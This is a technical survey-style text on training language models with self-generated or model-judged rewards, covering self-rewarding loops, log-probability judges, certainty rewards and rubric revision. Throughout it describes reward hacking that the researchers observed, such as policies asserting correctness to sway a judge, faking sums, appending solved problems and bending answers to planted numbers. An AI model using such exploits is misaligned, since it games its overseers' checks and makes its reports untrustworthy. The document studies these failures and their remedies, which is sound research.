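URPO and DeepSeekMath-V2 trained their judging roles on labelled examples. A model that already follows instructions can grade with little or no such training. The model receives one of its own answers with a prompt to rate it, and the rating becomes the policy's reward.

### The self-rewarding loop

The design goes back to Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They started from a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. People had ranked the answers in the grading examples. A model wrote the justifications and scores, and the team kept only those that put the answers in the same order as the human ranking. After that, no new human labels entered the loop. Each round had four steps:

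1. A fixed chat model writes new prompts.
2. The policy writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same weights grade each answer out of 5 against a short rubric and briefly justify the score. They do this three times, and the average becomes the answer's score.
4. The best and worst answers form a preference pair, unless their scores tie, and the policy trains on these pairs with DPO.

The updated policy then writes and grades the answers for the next round. The policy's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 9.9% before self-labelling to 15.4% after the first round and 20.4% after the second.

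The judge also improved, although the loop added no grading examples. Its rankings of answer pairs matched human rankings 78.7% of the time at first, then 80.4%, then 81.7%. Yuan and colleagues suspect a model that follows instructions better also follows grading instructions better.

Some of the gain may come from longer answers. The average answer more than doubled in length over the two rounds, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have affected the comparisons. Although the policy graded its own answers, the team used a separate model to decide when to stop training in each round. Every 200 training steps, Claude 2 compared the policy's new answers with its previous ones.

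The model's agreement with human rankings depended heavily on the wording of the grading prompt. Before any training on grading examples, it agreed 65.1% of the time when the prompt told it to award points for separate qualities, such as relevance and clarity, and 26.6% of the time when the prompt told it to choose among five descriptions of overall quality. Yuan and colleagues tested the loop in a single setting and left open whether reward hacking could occur in it.

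### Gains that shrink over rounds

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) ran the loop for longer on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and added a rule favouring shorter answers when scores were close. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 26.9% after the first round, then 30.4%, 34.9% and 35.5% after the next three. The fourth round added only 0.6 points, and the Arena-Hard score fell from 28.2% to 27.3%, a change within the margin of error.

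The paper criticises the loop for training the model to write answers but not to judge them, and adds a third role for the model, the meta-judge. The model grades each answer eleven times. It then takes the answer whose scores varied most and compares pairs of its gradings to decide which one applied the rubric better. The model trains on the better gradings as well as the better answers. With this method, the win rate reached 39.4% in the fourth round. In the first round, training on the model's own grades gave a win rate of 27.9%, against 24.6% with a separate 34-billion-parameter reward model. The researchers suspect that the larger model favoured long answers.

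Smaller or weaker models fared worse. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with about 7 billion parameters and measured their accuracy on five tests with known answers. The prompted version of the loop lost accuracy from the first round. The researchers concluded that models of this size grade poorly when prompted, and ran their main experiments with the implicit reward, which DICE also uses. The table shows Llama 3's average accuracy in per cent.

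| Rounds of self-labelling | Plain loop | CREAM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2 | 80.2 |
| 1 | 81.0 | 81.7 |
| 2 | 80.7 | 83.4 |
| 3 | 79.3 | 83.7 |
| 4 | 75.6 | 83.1 |
| 5 | 68.6 | 82.7 |

Llama 2, the weaker model, fell from 49.4% to 40.1% in two rounds of the plain loop. With an outside reward model that also used the tests' known answers, it rose to 59.4%. Because that reward model had access to the answers, 59.4% is a ceiling for the loop and not a fair test of whether a separate judge helps.

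Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to forced choices between answers of similar quality. The labels are then mostly noise, and the next version trains on them as if they were correct. In the plain loop, successive versions of Llama 3 agreed on the order of only 39% of pairs, fewer than random rankings would. CREAM uses this agreement to set how much the labels count. If C is the share of pairs on which the current and previous versions agree, CREAM gives the usual DPO loss a weight of C and the loss for the opposite label a weight of 1 − C. The total is lowest when the gap between the two implicit rewards equals log(C / (1 − C)). With C at 0.73, the first value measured for CREAM, that gap is about 1, whereas ordinary DPO would keep widening it.

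Comparing labels from successive versions of a model catches noise, because noisy labels change from one version to the next, but it misses errors that every version makes. By the second round, successive versions of CREAM's model agreed on 92% of pairs, yet no method in the comparison ranked more than about 70% of pairs correctly.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical paper, is more favourable to repeated rounds. It proves that a single round can fail with a probability of at least roughly √(κ₀/n), where n is the number of samples and κ₀ is larger for a poorer starting model. Over further rounds, the influence of the starting model shrinks exponentially. In this account, the model spends the early rounds rewarding its own most confident outputs rather than fitting any outside preference, and it learns efficiently only once its behaviour settles. That helps if the confident outputs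 are mostly good, which was apparently not the case for Llama 2 in the *CREAM* experiments.

### The probability of "Yes" as a reward

The self-rewarding loop turns grades into preference pairs and trains in a few long rounds. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) instead uses the judge's response as a reward throughout training. In this method, RLME, the policy solves a problem, and then the problem, solution and final answer go into a second prompt that ends with a question such as "Is the answer correct?" The reward is the log probability the judge gives to "Yes". The judge writes no reasoning before it responds.

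The reward is −0.11 if the judge gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9, −0.69 at 0.5 and −2.30 at 0.1. The policy writes six solutions to each problem and trains on their rewards with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. If two solutions got 0.9, two got 0.5 and two got 0.1, the average reward would be −1.03, and subtracting it would give adjusted rewards of +0.93, +0.34 and −1.27.

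The update trains the model only on its solutions, so it doesn't directly make the model more likely to respond "Yes", even when the judge and the policy share all their weights. The judge can still change as a side effect of learning to write different solutions.

The main experiment trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model with no instruction training, on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The policy judged its own answers as it trained. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, and the curve stayed close to that of an identical policy rewarded for matching the known answers. Some of the early gain may come from the base model learning the answer format, since the checker only accepted answers in a marked box at the end of the solution. The paper does not separate this effect from improvement at solving the problems.

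Rentschler and Roberts tested whether the judge had to be updated during training by replacing it with a frozen copy of the starting model. Accuracy hardly differed, and they inferred that this kind of training has little effect on a model's ability to judge. They also tried frozen judges from other model families, and found that the choice of judge mattered less than the choice of policy model. But with two of the judges, SmolLM3 and Gemma 3, accuracy peaked and then began to fall.

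### The collapse under longer training

The self-judging policy declined in the same way when Rentschler and Roberts trained it far beyond the point where its accuracy levelled off. Accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, a clear case of over-optimisation.

The solutions had become formulaic, with the final answer repeated many times or a claim that the only logical conclusion was that the answer was correct. The researchers compare the judge's weakness to acquiescence bias in surveys, where respondents tend to agree with any statement put to them.

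One hacked solution is for a problem in which a customer orders two burgers at $3.20, two portions of fries at $1.90 and two milkshakes at $2.40, and needs to spend $18 for free delivery. The order comes to $15, so the customer needs to spend $3 more. The policy gave an answer of 12 before doing any calculation, gave the order's total as $18, and then wrote 18 − 18 + 12 = 12.

A model that had recently solved over 90% of such problems should be able to detect this. But the judge has to respond without working through the sums, so it can pass a solution that looks finished and sounds certain. Early stopping avoids the collapse but doesn't fix the judge's weakness, and it requires known answers to tell when accuracy starts to fall.

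It is less clear whether a frozen judge would have lasted longer. Live and frozen judges matched closely in the shorter runs, but the extended runs with a single judge used the live one.

### A panel of judges against a few known answers

Rentschler and Roberts tried two remedies. They first replaced the single judge with a panel of four: the live policy and three frozen models from other families (Llama 3.2, SmolLM3 and Mistral Nemo). The reward was the average of the four log-probabilities.

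This average drops sharply when judges disagree. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the reward is −1.16, which is worse than the −0.69 that four undecided judges would produce. To score well, the policy therefore had to persuade nearly the whole panel, and it did so with stock phrases that most of the judges accepted. The reward curve was smoother than with one judge, but accuracy collapsed again. Using models from different developers did not help enough, because they shared the weakness. Accuracy had already slipped when SmolLM3 was the only judge.

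The other remedy kept the self-judging policy but put the correct answer into the judge's prompt for a small share of the problems. The judge answered the same question as before, but on those problems it could compare two numbers instead of assessing an argument. With the correct answer on 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable throughout the long run. With 1%, it declined only slightly. A training batch held 96 problems, so 1% is about one problem per update.

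The paper attributes this to problems with known answers anchoring the judge's notion of correctness. But the judge is not trained on these problems, so the effect more likely comes through the policy, which cannot tell which problems have a known answer. A hypothetical example shows why a few such problems could be enough to discourage hacking. Suppose a judge without the answer gives an honest solution a "Yes" probability of 0.9 and a hacked one 0.99, while a judge with the answer gives a correct solution 0.99 and a hacked one 0.001. In log probability, hacking then gains 0.095 on an ordinary problem and loses 6.9 on a problem with a known answer.

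| Share of problems with a known answer | Average gain from hacking | Average loss from hacking |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.095 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.094 | 0.069 |
| 10% | 0.086 | 0.690 |

At a 10% check rate, hacking loses eight times as much as it gains. At 1%, the loss and gain nearly balance, similar to the slight decline in the experiment. The exact figures depend on the assumed probabilities, but the logarithm penalises a confident "No" so heavily that rare checks have a large effect.

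### Questions that an answer key cannot settle

A developer can use a prompted judge to reward qualities that a checker of final answers would miss. Also asking the judge whether the solution was between 200 and 500 characters long, with the character count in the prompt, nearly halved the length of solutions without a significant loss of accuracy.

Rentschler and Roberts also tested for rationalisation. Each problem statement included the correct answer during training, but they replaced it with a random number at test time. In one problem, a program has 60 downloads in its first month, three times as many in its second, and 30% fewer in its third month than in its second, for a total of 366. When the problem stated that the answer was 540, a policy first reached 366 several times, then changed the third month's figure to 300 so that the total came to 540.

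Policies trained by checking answers learned to do this, as did policies whose judge was asked whether the answer was correct. The researchers then asked the judge instead whether the whole solution led logically from the problem to an answer, even if that answer did not match the correct one. The resulting policy largely ignored the planted numbers and solved over 80% of the problems.

Rentschler and Roberts also trained a policy to rely on a supplied passage when answering questions. A reward for matching the known answer produced 61.8% accuracy on a test whose passages contradict common knowledge. When the reward also included the policy's own judgement of whether the passage supported the answer, accuracy rose to 70.4%, but average accuracy on ordinary reading questions fell from 62.1% to 57.0%. Rentschler and Roberts recommend using such judgements alongside known answers, not in place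 of them. None of these results required the judge to share the policy's weights, so they are evidence for prompted judges in general.

### Bias before training and exploitation during it

A judge can be biased before any training begins. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 could often tell their own text from text by other models or people. When they fine-tuned models to be better or worse at this, the models that recognised their own text more reliably also favoured it more strongly. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, traced the preference to familiarity: compared with human graders, models gave higher marks to text to which they assigned a higher probability, whoever had written it.

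These two forms of bias would affect a self-judging policy differently. In the loops above, the judge compares the policy's answers only with one another, so an equal bonus for all of its own answers would cancel out. Both answers in a DPO pair would receive the bonus, and RLME would subtract it with the group's average. A bias towards familiar text does not cancel out, because some of the policy's answers are more typical of it than others. The judge would favour the typical answers, training would make them more likely, and a live judge would then find them even more familiar. This could narrow the range of answers without improving them.

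Sharing a conversation can also distort grading. Pan, He, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, had a language model repeatedly revise essays using a model judge's feedback. Over the revisions, the judge's scores drifted away from human readers' scores, although nobody updated any weights. The size of the gap depended on the size of the model, and the gap tended to be wider when the author and the judge saw the same earlier drafts. DeepSeekMath-V2's generator likewise overrated proofs that it wrote and assessed in the same response. A developer can remove this problem without a second model by giving the judge only the question and the finished answer.

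In the runs with SmolLM3 and Gemma 3 as judges, the judges' weights never changed, so the flaws in their grading were there from the start. These flaws did no harm at first, presumably because an untrained policy seldom writes the answers that trigger them. A judge could therefore seem reliable when tested on the starting policy's answers, and training could still go wrong later, once the policy had learned to write answers that the judge misgrades.

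Training can also make the judge worse if it shares weights with the model being trained. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* gives the clearest measurements. At the start, when the meta-judge compared two gradings of the same answer, it chose the one with the higher score 63% of the time. After one round of training on its own choices, it did so 98% of the time. When the two scores were equal, its rate of choosing the grading it read first rose from 48% to 88%. After two rounds, the judge's average score for a set of answers from the starting model had risen from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5, a change due entirely to the judge. The researchers stopped training the judging role after the second round because of the bias towards the first position.

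RLME's live judge showed no comparable change, at least in the shorter runs, probably because RLME trains only on solutions, whereas the meta-judge's choices directly shape how the model grades. On this evidence, shared weights are riskier when the model also trains on its evaluations of its own grading.

### A recent case with story writing

Known answers are the most effective remedy so far, but many of the tasks people give language models don't have them. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) studies short stories and health advice, where a judge has to rely on a rubric.

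They start from the observation that a model can pick the better of two stories more easily than it can write the better one. Let μ be the average difference in quality between two of the policy's answers, and let ν be how much more often than half the time the judge picks the better one, with larger differences counting for more. Choosing between two answers then improves expected quality by

gap = μ × ν

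Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, two answers differ by 0.2 on average, and the judge picks the better one 70% of the time. The gap is then 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.04. In an idealised version of training, a small update improves the policy in proportion to this gap. The gap disappears if all the answers become equally good, or if the judge can no longer tell them apart. If the policy finds answers that fool the judge and the better answer wins only 45% of the time, the gap is −0.01 and training makes the policy worse.

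Motwani's team saw this kind of failure when they trained Qwen3-4B to write stories with a fixed rubric and a score for each story. The training reward rose almost to its maximum, but the stories' win rate against those of the untrained model did not consistently improve. The trained model repeated phrases more often, and some stories contained strings of stray symbols or non-English text. In the opening sentence of one story, a run of symbols appeared where the name of a newspaper seemed to belong. The team attributes such artefacts to training directly on a self-verification signal.

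In another experiment, models trained on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence, kept scoring higher on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined.

The RcRL method changes both the reward and the rubric. A frozen copy of the starting model compares the policy's eight stories in pairs, and a story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins, so the average reward is always one half, however generous the judge is. Training begins with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps until there are 13. The newest criterion always gets half the weight, and the older ones share the rest. This shifts the policy to a new target at about the point where the old one would become misleading.

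The table shows how often GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's stories to those of the starting model.

| What the judge does | Fixed rubric | Criteria added one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Scores each story | 57.5% | 55.7% |
| Compares two stories | 69.6% | 73.9% |

Most of the improvement came from comparing stories instead of scoring them. Adding criteria gradually seemed to add 4 points to the win rate, but this benefit is harder to establish because three random orderings of the criteria gave win rates from 73.9% to 81.0%, a spread of about 7 points. The gradual rubric mattered more on health questions. It raised the improvement over the starting model from 8.3% to 13.4% when answers were scored individually, and comparing answers in pairs added only about another point. Motwani and colleagues suggest that health criteria, such as whether a response lists side effects, are easier to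 score directly.

Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and also preferred RcRL's to the starting model's, in 70.5% of cases. RcRL kept improving for more than 1,000 steps, whereas the fixed-rubric runs levelled off within a few hundred. RcRL's judge was frozen at the start of training, so it had the policy's initial knowledge but none of its later changes. The paper includes no run with a judge that was updated alongside the policy, so it doesn't show whether freezing the judge helped RcRL keep improving.

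## Frozen discriminators and discriminators that change with the policy

RcRL's frozen judge kept working for more than 1,000 steps, but a frozen discriminator gives an answer the same score at the end of training as at the start. If it overrates some unusual kind of answer, it will keep doing so, and the policy has the whole run to find that kind of answer. Separate weights prevent the policy's updates from damaging the discriminator, but also from correcting this error.

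### How a rare error takes over

The factor exp(r/β) from the DPO derivation can make a rare error dominate the policy's answers. Suppose a reward model gives every answer the same, correct score, except for one kind that it overrates by 5 points. The reference model produces that kind once in 100,000 answers. The optimal policy produces it 0.15% of the time with β at 1, 18% with β at 0.5 and 73% with β at 0.4. A check of 10,000 answers from the reference model would probably have missed the error.

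Training changes the policy's answers gradually, because it can only reinforce answers that the policy has already written. This fits D2PO's finding that frozen reward models lost accuracy as the policy's answers changed.

An update to the discriminator can interrupt this process if it arrives in time and carries the right information. An early update can easily miss the error, because a batch of 100 newly labelled answers would probably contain no example of an error that appears in 0.15% of answers, but about 18 examples once it appears in 18%. The source of the information matters as much as the timing. People or a checking program can label the policy's latest answers, but if the discriminator changes only because the policy does, or trains on its own scores, nothing outside the system corrects it.

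### Rewarding a model's own certainty

One experiment supports using a discriminator that changes with the policy, even without outside labels. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Intuitor, which uses the policy's own certainty about the text it writes as the reward. It has no reward model, grading prompt or known answers.

At each position in an answer, a language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Intuitor compares these probabilities, p, with a uniform distribution, U, which treats all |V| tokens as equally likely:

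certainty at one position = KL(U ‖ p) = −(1/|V|) × Σ log(|V| × p(v))

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The answer's self-certainty is the average of the result over all positions, and GRPO compares it with the self-certainty of the other answers to the same problem. The table applies the formula to a vocabulary of four tokens.

| Probabilities of the four tokens | Certainty |
|---|---|
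| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.43 |
| 0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.27 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.08 |

In the third row, oddly, a model that splits its probability between two tokens scores higher than a model that puts 70% on one, because it gives the remaining tokens less probability. The measure also has no upper limit, since it keeps growing as the probabilities of the unlikely tokens approach zero. It doesn't depend on whether the answer is right.

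The case for rewarding a model's own certainty anyway is that language models tend to be less certain when they lack the knowledge to solve a problem. Zhao's team trained Qwen2.5 models this way on 7,500 competition problems from MATH, using 128 problems and seven answers to each per update. The 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 500 test problems rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% for the same model rewarded for matching the known answers. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, its accuracy rose from 9.3% to 15.3%, while the version rewarded for matching known answers scored 8.5%.

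### A frozen judge exploited by step 100

Zhao and colleagues then compared two sources for the reward. In one run, a frozen copy of the base model computed the certainty of the policy's answers, while in the other, the changing policy computed it. Both runs used small updates of 224 answers.

With the frozen copy as judge, the policy found an exploit at around step 100. It answered the question and then appended another problem that was already solved. Its answers suddenly became much longer, and its accuracy collapsed. The exploit presumably works because self-certainty is an average over tokens. If 400 tokens of real working average 15 and the policy adds 400 predictable tokens that average 25, the answer's score rises to 20. With the live policy as judge, training stayed stable throughout the comparison, and the researchers concluded that a reward that changes with the policy prevents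 this exploit.

The model that judged itself outlasted the one with a separate judge, which counts against the view that self-judging is riskier. But the frozen judge was only an earlier copy of the policy. It applied the same measure and had no labels of its own. A frozen reward model trained on human preferences might fail at a different point and in a different way.

It is also unclear why a live judge would resist this trick, because a policy that often appends solved problems would become more certain of them too. An appendix to the paper suggests that the protection is limited. A 7-billion-parameter model already tended to solve the given problem and then start on an unrelated one, and training it on live self-certainty with the original recipe strengthened the habit. Training ran smoothly after the team simplified the prompt, sampled more answers per problem and cut the learning rate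 to a third. With the higher learning rate, accuracy rose briefly and then fell.

### Longer runs with a live judge

The main Intuitor runs trained models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters for 58 steps, or one pass through the problems. Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, repeated these runs for up to 340 steps with the same learning rate and almost the same number of answers per update.

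The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K, the school maths problems that RLME also used, peaked at 72.9% at step 40. It fell to 64.8% at step 80, 22.4% at step 160 and zero from step 200. Its answers shrank from about 990 tokens to about 100, and the entropy of its token choices, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, fell from 2.4 nats to 0.08 by step 60. The policy had settled on a short template that it produced almost deterministically. The larger model's accuracy lasted longer but also fell to zero. When the reward came from known answers and the recipe was otherwise the same, both models kept about 98% of their peak accuracy to the end, which rules out long training alone as the cause.

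Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, report that Qwen3-1.7B's average self-certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54 between steps 30 and 80, while its accuracy on MATH fell from 73.43% to zero. This is a clear case of over-optimisation, and it happened with a judge that changed with the policy, within a single pass through the training problems.

One of their examples shows a less complete failure. The problem asks for the sum of the proper divisors of 284, which is 220, and then for the sum of the proper divisors of that number. Late in training, the policy calculated that 284 ÷ 2 is 142 but left 142 out of its list of divisors. It checked the list several times and still used a total of 78. Its self-certainty on this wrong solution was 101.60, compared with 93.74 for the correct solution it wrote earlier in training.

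The paper also gives a small mathematical model in which accuracy rises and then falls. A policy can give three answers to one problem: a common wrong answer, the right one, and a rare wrong answer that it writes with the most certainty. Their certainties are 0, 1 and 2, plus a component that all three share. After t units of training, the probability of each answer is its starting probability times exp(certainty × t), rescaled so that the three probabilities add up to 1.

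| Training, t | Common wrong answer | Right answer | Rare wrong answer | Average certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 19.0% | 1.0% | 0.21 |
| 2.19 | 24.2% | 51.5% | 24.2% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.0% | 25.3% | 72.7% | 1.71 |
| 6 | 0.0% | 4.5% | 95.5% | 1.95 |

Early in training, probability moves mostly from the common wrong answer to the right one, because the right answer is more certain than the common one and far less rare than the third. Later the rare answer overtakes the right one. The gaps in certainty between the three answers stay constant in this model, so a frozen copy of the starting policy would have ranked them in the same order. Neither freezing the judge nor updating it from the policy would fix the problem, because the fault lies in the certainty measure itself.

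### Why the certainty experiments disagree

The runs with a live judge differ in length, in model and in learning rate. The table sets them out.

| Experiment | Model | Learning rate | Steps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, main runs | Qwen2.5, 1.5 and 3 billion | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 58 | Gains held to the end |
| Zhao and colleagues, revised recipe | Qwen2.5, 7 and 14 billion | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 117 | Gains held to the end |
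| Joarder and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 340 | Peak at step 40, zero on GSM8K from step 200 |
| Joarder and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 240 | Zero on GSM8K from step 100 |
| Joarder and colleagues | Qwen3 base, 1.7 billion | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 200 | 76.0% on GSM8K at step 40, 61.5% at the end |
| Lu, Yang and colleagues | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 115 | 73.4% on MATH at step 30, zero at step 80 |

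For the two smaller Qwen2.5 models, training length explains most of the disagreement. The original runs ended at step 58, when the longer runs were at or just past their peak. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the learning rate matters more. The run that collapsed at step 100 used a rate that Zhao's team had already found too high for that model, and training at their lower rate continued for at least 117 steps without collapsing.

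The two Qwen3 runs are harder to reconcile, since one model declined and the other failed completely in fewer steps. They used different versions of the model, and the run that failed also used smaller updates. Chance may also have contributed, because most of these results come from single runs. In another experiment by Lu, Yang and colleagues, Intuitor's accuracy fell only from 69.7% to 62.7%.

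The comparison of frozen and live judges still suggests that a live judge delays failure. Each update in that comparison used few answers, so by step 100 the policy had written about 22,400, as many as in 25 steps of the main runs. The policy with the frozen judge had already failed by then. The live judges in the longer experiments mostly peaked after at least that many answers, though some failed just as early when counted in update steps. Those experiments had no frozen judge for comparison, so the size of the advantage remains uncertain. RLME found little difference between live and frozen judges in short runs, and its live judge also failed in long ones.

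Both groups that documented the collapse also proposed repairs that need no outside labels. Joarder and colleagues combined self-certainty with a reward for agreement among the policy's final answers. The agreement reward alone had failed in the opposite way. The policy wrote long, rambling answers that all ended in the same result, and its GSM8K accuracy fell from 71.8% to zero within 20 steps. The combination delayed the smallest model's collapse to about step 250. With an extra penalty on the 2% of tokens that contribute most to the loss of entropy, that model completed all 340 steps and kept 89% of its peak GSM8K accuracy.

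The other repair, selective internal feedback (SIF), sorts an answer's tokens by certainty and compares answers at ten levels, from the most certain tokens to the least. An answer must win at eight of the ten levels to beat another, and it earns a reward only if it beats at least three-quarters of the answers it is compared with. SIF also ignores answers shorter than 550 tokens, which rules out short templates. In the experiment where Intuitor fell by 7 points, SIF fell by 0.7. These methods make one kind of degenerate answer less likely to earn a reward, but they still reward a confident mistake that most of the policy's answers share.

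### New labels on the policy's new answers

Labels from outside can catch such a mistake. In 2019, Ziegler's team tested the value of these labels by training two summarisation policies. For the first, people labelled only the starting model's answers, and the reward model then stayed fixed. For the second, people kept labelling the current policy's answers, and the team retrained the reward model on the growing dataset. On TL;DR, a Reddit summarisation task, labellers preferred the second policy's summaries 71% of the time.

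D2PO and Cooper update separate discriminators in a similar way. D2PO uses a few gold labels on recent answers, and Cooper uses a program that checks solutions. In all three systems, new labels can correct the discriminator's errors because they can contradict its current scores.

Ziegler's labellers both supplied the training labels and judged the final results, so the 71% shows only that the updated reward model followed their preferences better. Those preferences included the liking for copied sentences.

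### R2M: following the policy without new labels

Labelling is slow, and retraining a whole reward model at every step takes a lot of compute. Huang and colleagues avoid both in R2M, which gives a separate reward model access to the policy's hidden states. An added module combines the reward model's own summary of an answer with what the policy computed for the same text. It does this through cross-attention, a way for one network to pick out relevant parts of another's activations. The original summary has nearly all the weight at first, and the combined one gains weight on a fixed schedule. Training updates only the new module and the final scoring layer, while the language model inside the reward model stays frozen.

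For each prompt, R2M labels the answer that the reward model scored highest as chosen and the one it scored lowest as rejected. It then applies the Bradley-Terry loss to this pair, plus a second term that pushes the scores in a group apart.

An update of this kind widens the lead the reward model already gives one answer, so it cannot directly reverse the ranking of the pair it trains on. The silver labels had the same effect on the self-judging policy in the D2PO illustration. Separate weights do not prevent this, because the contamination comes from the labels.

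One useful comparison in the experiments is a reward model that takes no hidden states as input and updates only its scoring layer on its own labels. The win rates in the table are adjusted for length on the AlpacaEval 2.0 dialogue test but not for summaries. All the policies were trained with RLOO, which compares each answer's score with the average score of the other answers in its group.

| Reward model | Dialogue, Qwen2.5-3B | Dialogue, Llama 3 8B | Summaries, Pythia-2.8B |
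|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 21.9 | 28.4 | 75.3 |
| Trained further on gold labels, then frozen | 22.8 | 30.5 | 67.3 |
| Scoring layer updated on its own labels | 23.2 | 31.0 | 66.9 |
| R2M | 24.8 | 34.5 | 81.6 |

Updating the scoring layer on its own labels slightly improved results on dialogue but worsened them on summaries. Further training on gold labels worsened the summary results about as much, so the self-assigned labels may not be the cause. Full R2M did best in every column, and the hidden states seem to be the reason. When the researchers replaced them with random noise in the Llama experiment, the win rate dropped to 25.4, below the frozen reward model's.

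R2M also made the reward model more accurate on labelled pairs it had not trained on. The frozen model picked the preferred answer 72.3% of the time, compared with 77.4% after a run of R2M with the Qwen policy and 78.6% with the Llama policy. This is surprising because R2M adds no labels. A possible explanation is that the reward model is most likely to order two answers correctly when they are the highest- and lowest-scoring in a group. The new module could then learn from fairly clean labels how the policy's activations relate to quality, and use that on closer pairs. If so, it would also learn the reward model's mistakes on pairs that it scores far apart.

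Huang and colleagues also report that R2M gave higher rewards while the policy moved further from its starting point. This alone is weak evidence about over-optimisation, because the updates themselves push scores apart. The win rates are better evidence. The Llama policy's answers were also shorter on average with R2M than with the frozen reward model, so padding does not explain R2M's lead.

### SAVE: improving the reward model on its own scores

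*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) presents a related method, SAVE, which uses the training run to improve the reward model. Training needs only prompts. The policy writes the answers, and the reward model scores them and then learns from those scores. One baseline pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, as R2M does. Another estimates how well the policy does on a prompt by averaging the scores of a group of answers, whereas SAVE learns this estimate.

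The paper compares the updated reward model on six benchmarks with the original reward model and one that continued training on a fixed set of preferences. These benchmarks use other people's test pairs, so they don't measure whether a reward model correctly ranks the policy's latest answers, which is what over-optimisation depends on.

### EvoRS: changing the rules around a fixed judge

In tasks such as story writing, the reward depends on the judge's weights, the rubric, and the arithmetic that turns the judge's marks into a number. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) freezes the judge, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, and revises everything else that determines the reward.

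Their system starts with one rubric and a continuous score. Every five training steps, an AI agent reads samples of the policy's recent answers and a record of how each one earned its reward, and looks for a failure. It might find that the policy is exploiting a criterion, that the rubric misses a new kind of fault, or that all the answers now score about the same. The agent then drafts several small changes, and the system rescores the same answers with the old rules and each new version. It adopts the version that best fixes the failure without disturbing the scores of sound answers, or keeps the old rules if none does.

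The changes can affect how scores are combined as well as the criteria. Suppose a rubric has four criteria, and an answer full of invented statistics scores 9 out of 10 on each, while an honest answer scores 7. If a fifth criterion for factual support gave the first answer 2 and the second 8, their averages would be 7.6 and 7.2, so the answer with invented statistics would still rank higher. Deducting 3 points from the original four-criterion average for unsupported figures would put the honest answer ahead, 7 to 6.

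Li's team trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on writing and role-play, and three other models judged the results. The table also gives the share of answers that showed reward-hacking patterns from a list the agent never saw.

| Reward system | Writing quality | Hacking in writing | Role-play quality | Hacking in role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.9 | 7.7% | 60.9 | 6.1% |
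| One fixed rubric per task | 56.3 | 13.8% | 59.9 | 7.4% |
| One fixed rubric per prompt | 56.5 | 14.7% | 60.0 | 8.5% |
| Rubric that gains criteria during training | 56.2 | 11.0% | 59.6 | 9.6% |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 6.5% | 65.7 | 5.3% |

Every fixed rubric made hacking more common, and in role-play each one left the policy slightly worse than no training. EvoRS started from the same rules as the fixed rubric for each task, so the gap between those two rows comes from the revisions. It is large in role-play and under a point in writing.

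No person labelled anything during training. The revisions relied on a separate agent, rather than the policy itself, to identify faults in the policy's answers. A fault that neither the agent nor the frozen judge detects would remain after every revision.

The researchers also started a new run with the final rules from an earlier EvoRS run and kept them unchanged throughout. The policy scored 56.3 on writing and 60.6 on role-play, about the same as with the fixed rubrics. The final rules had presumably been written for the habits of a policy late in training. The new policy also had a whole run to find their weak points, whereas the rules in an ordinary EvoRS run could change every five steps.

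## How capable and how different a separate judge must be

EvoRS limited reward hacking with a frozen judge, but that judge had almost seven times as many parameters as the policy. Few setups can use a judge that much larger. A judge with its own weights may be too weak to detect an answer's flaws, or it may make the same mistakes as the policy.

### Two measures of a judge

Accepting a wrong answer is the most damaging error a judge can make in training, because the policy then learns to write more answers like it. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts. Suppose a judge gives five correct answers scores of 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.65 and 0.40, and five wrong ones 0.85, 0.68, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. If it accepts everything above 0.6, it accepts four of the correct answers and two of the wrong ones, so its false-positive rate is 40%. Raising the threshold to 0.75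 would cut the rate to 20%, but the judge would then reject three of the five correct answers.

The other common measure, AUC (area under the curve), is the chance that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. It does not depend on a threshold. The ten answers form 25 such pairs, and the judge orders 19 of them correctly, for an AUC of 0.76. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1. Both measures describe a judge on one set of answers, so a judge's scores on them can change as training changes the answers.

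### Twelve pairs of policy and judge

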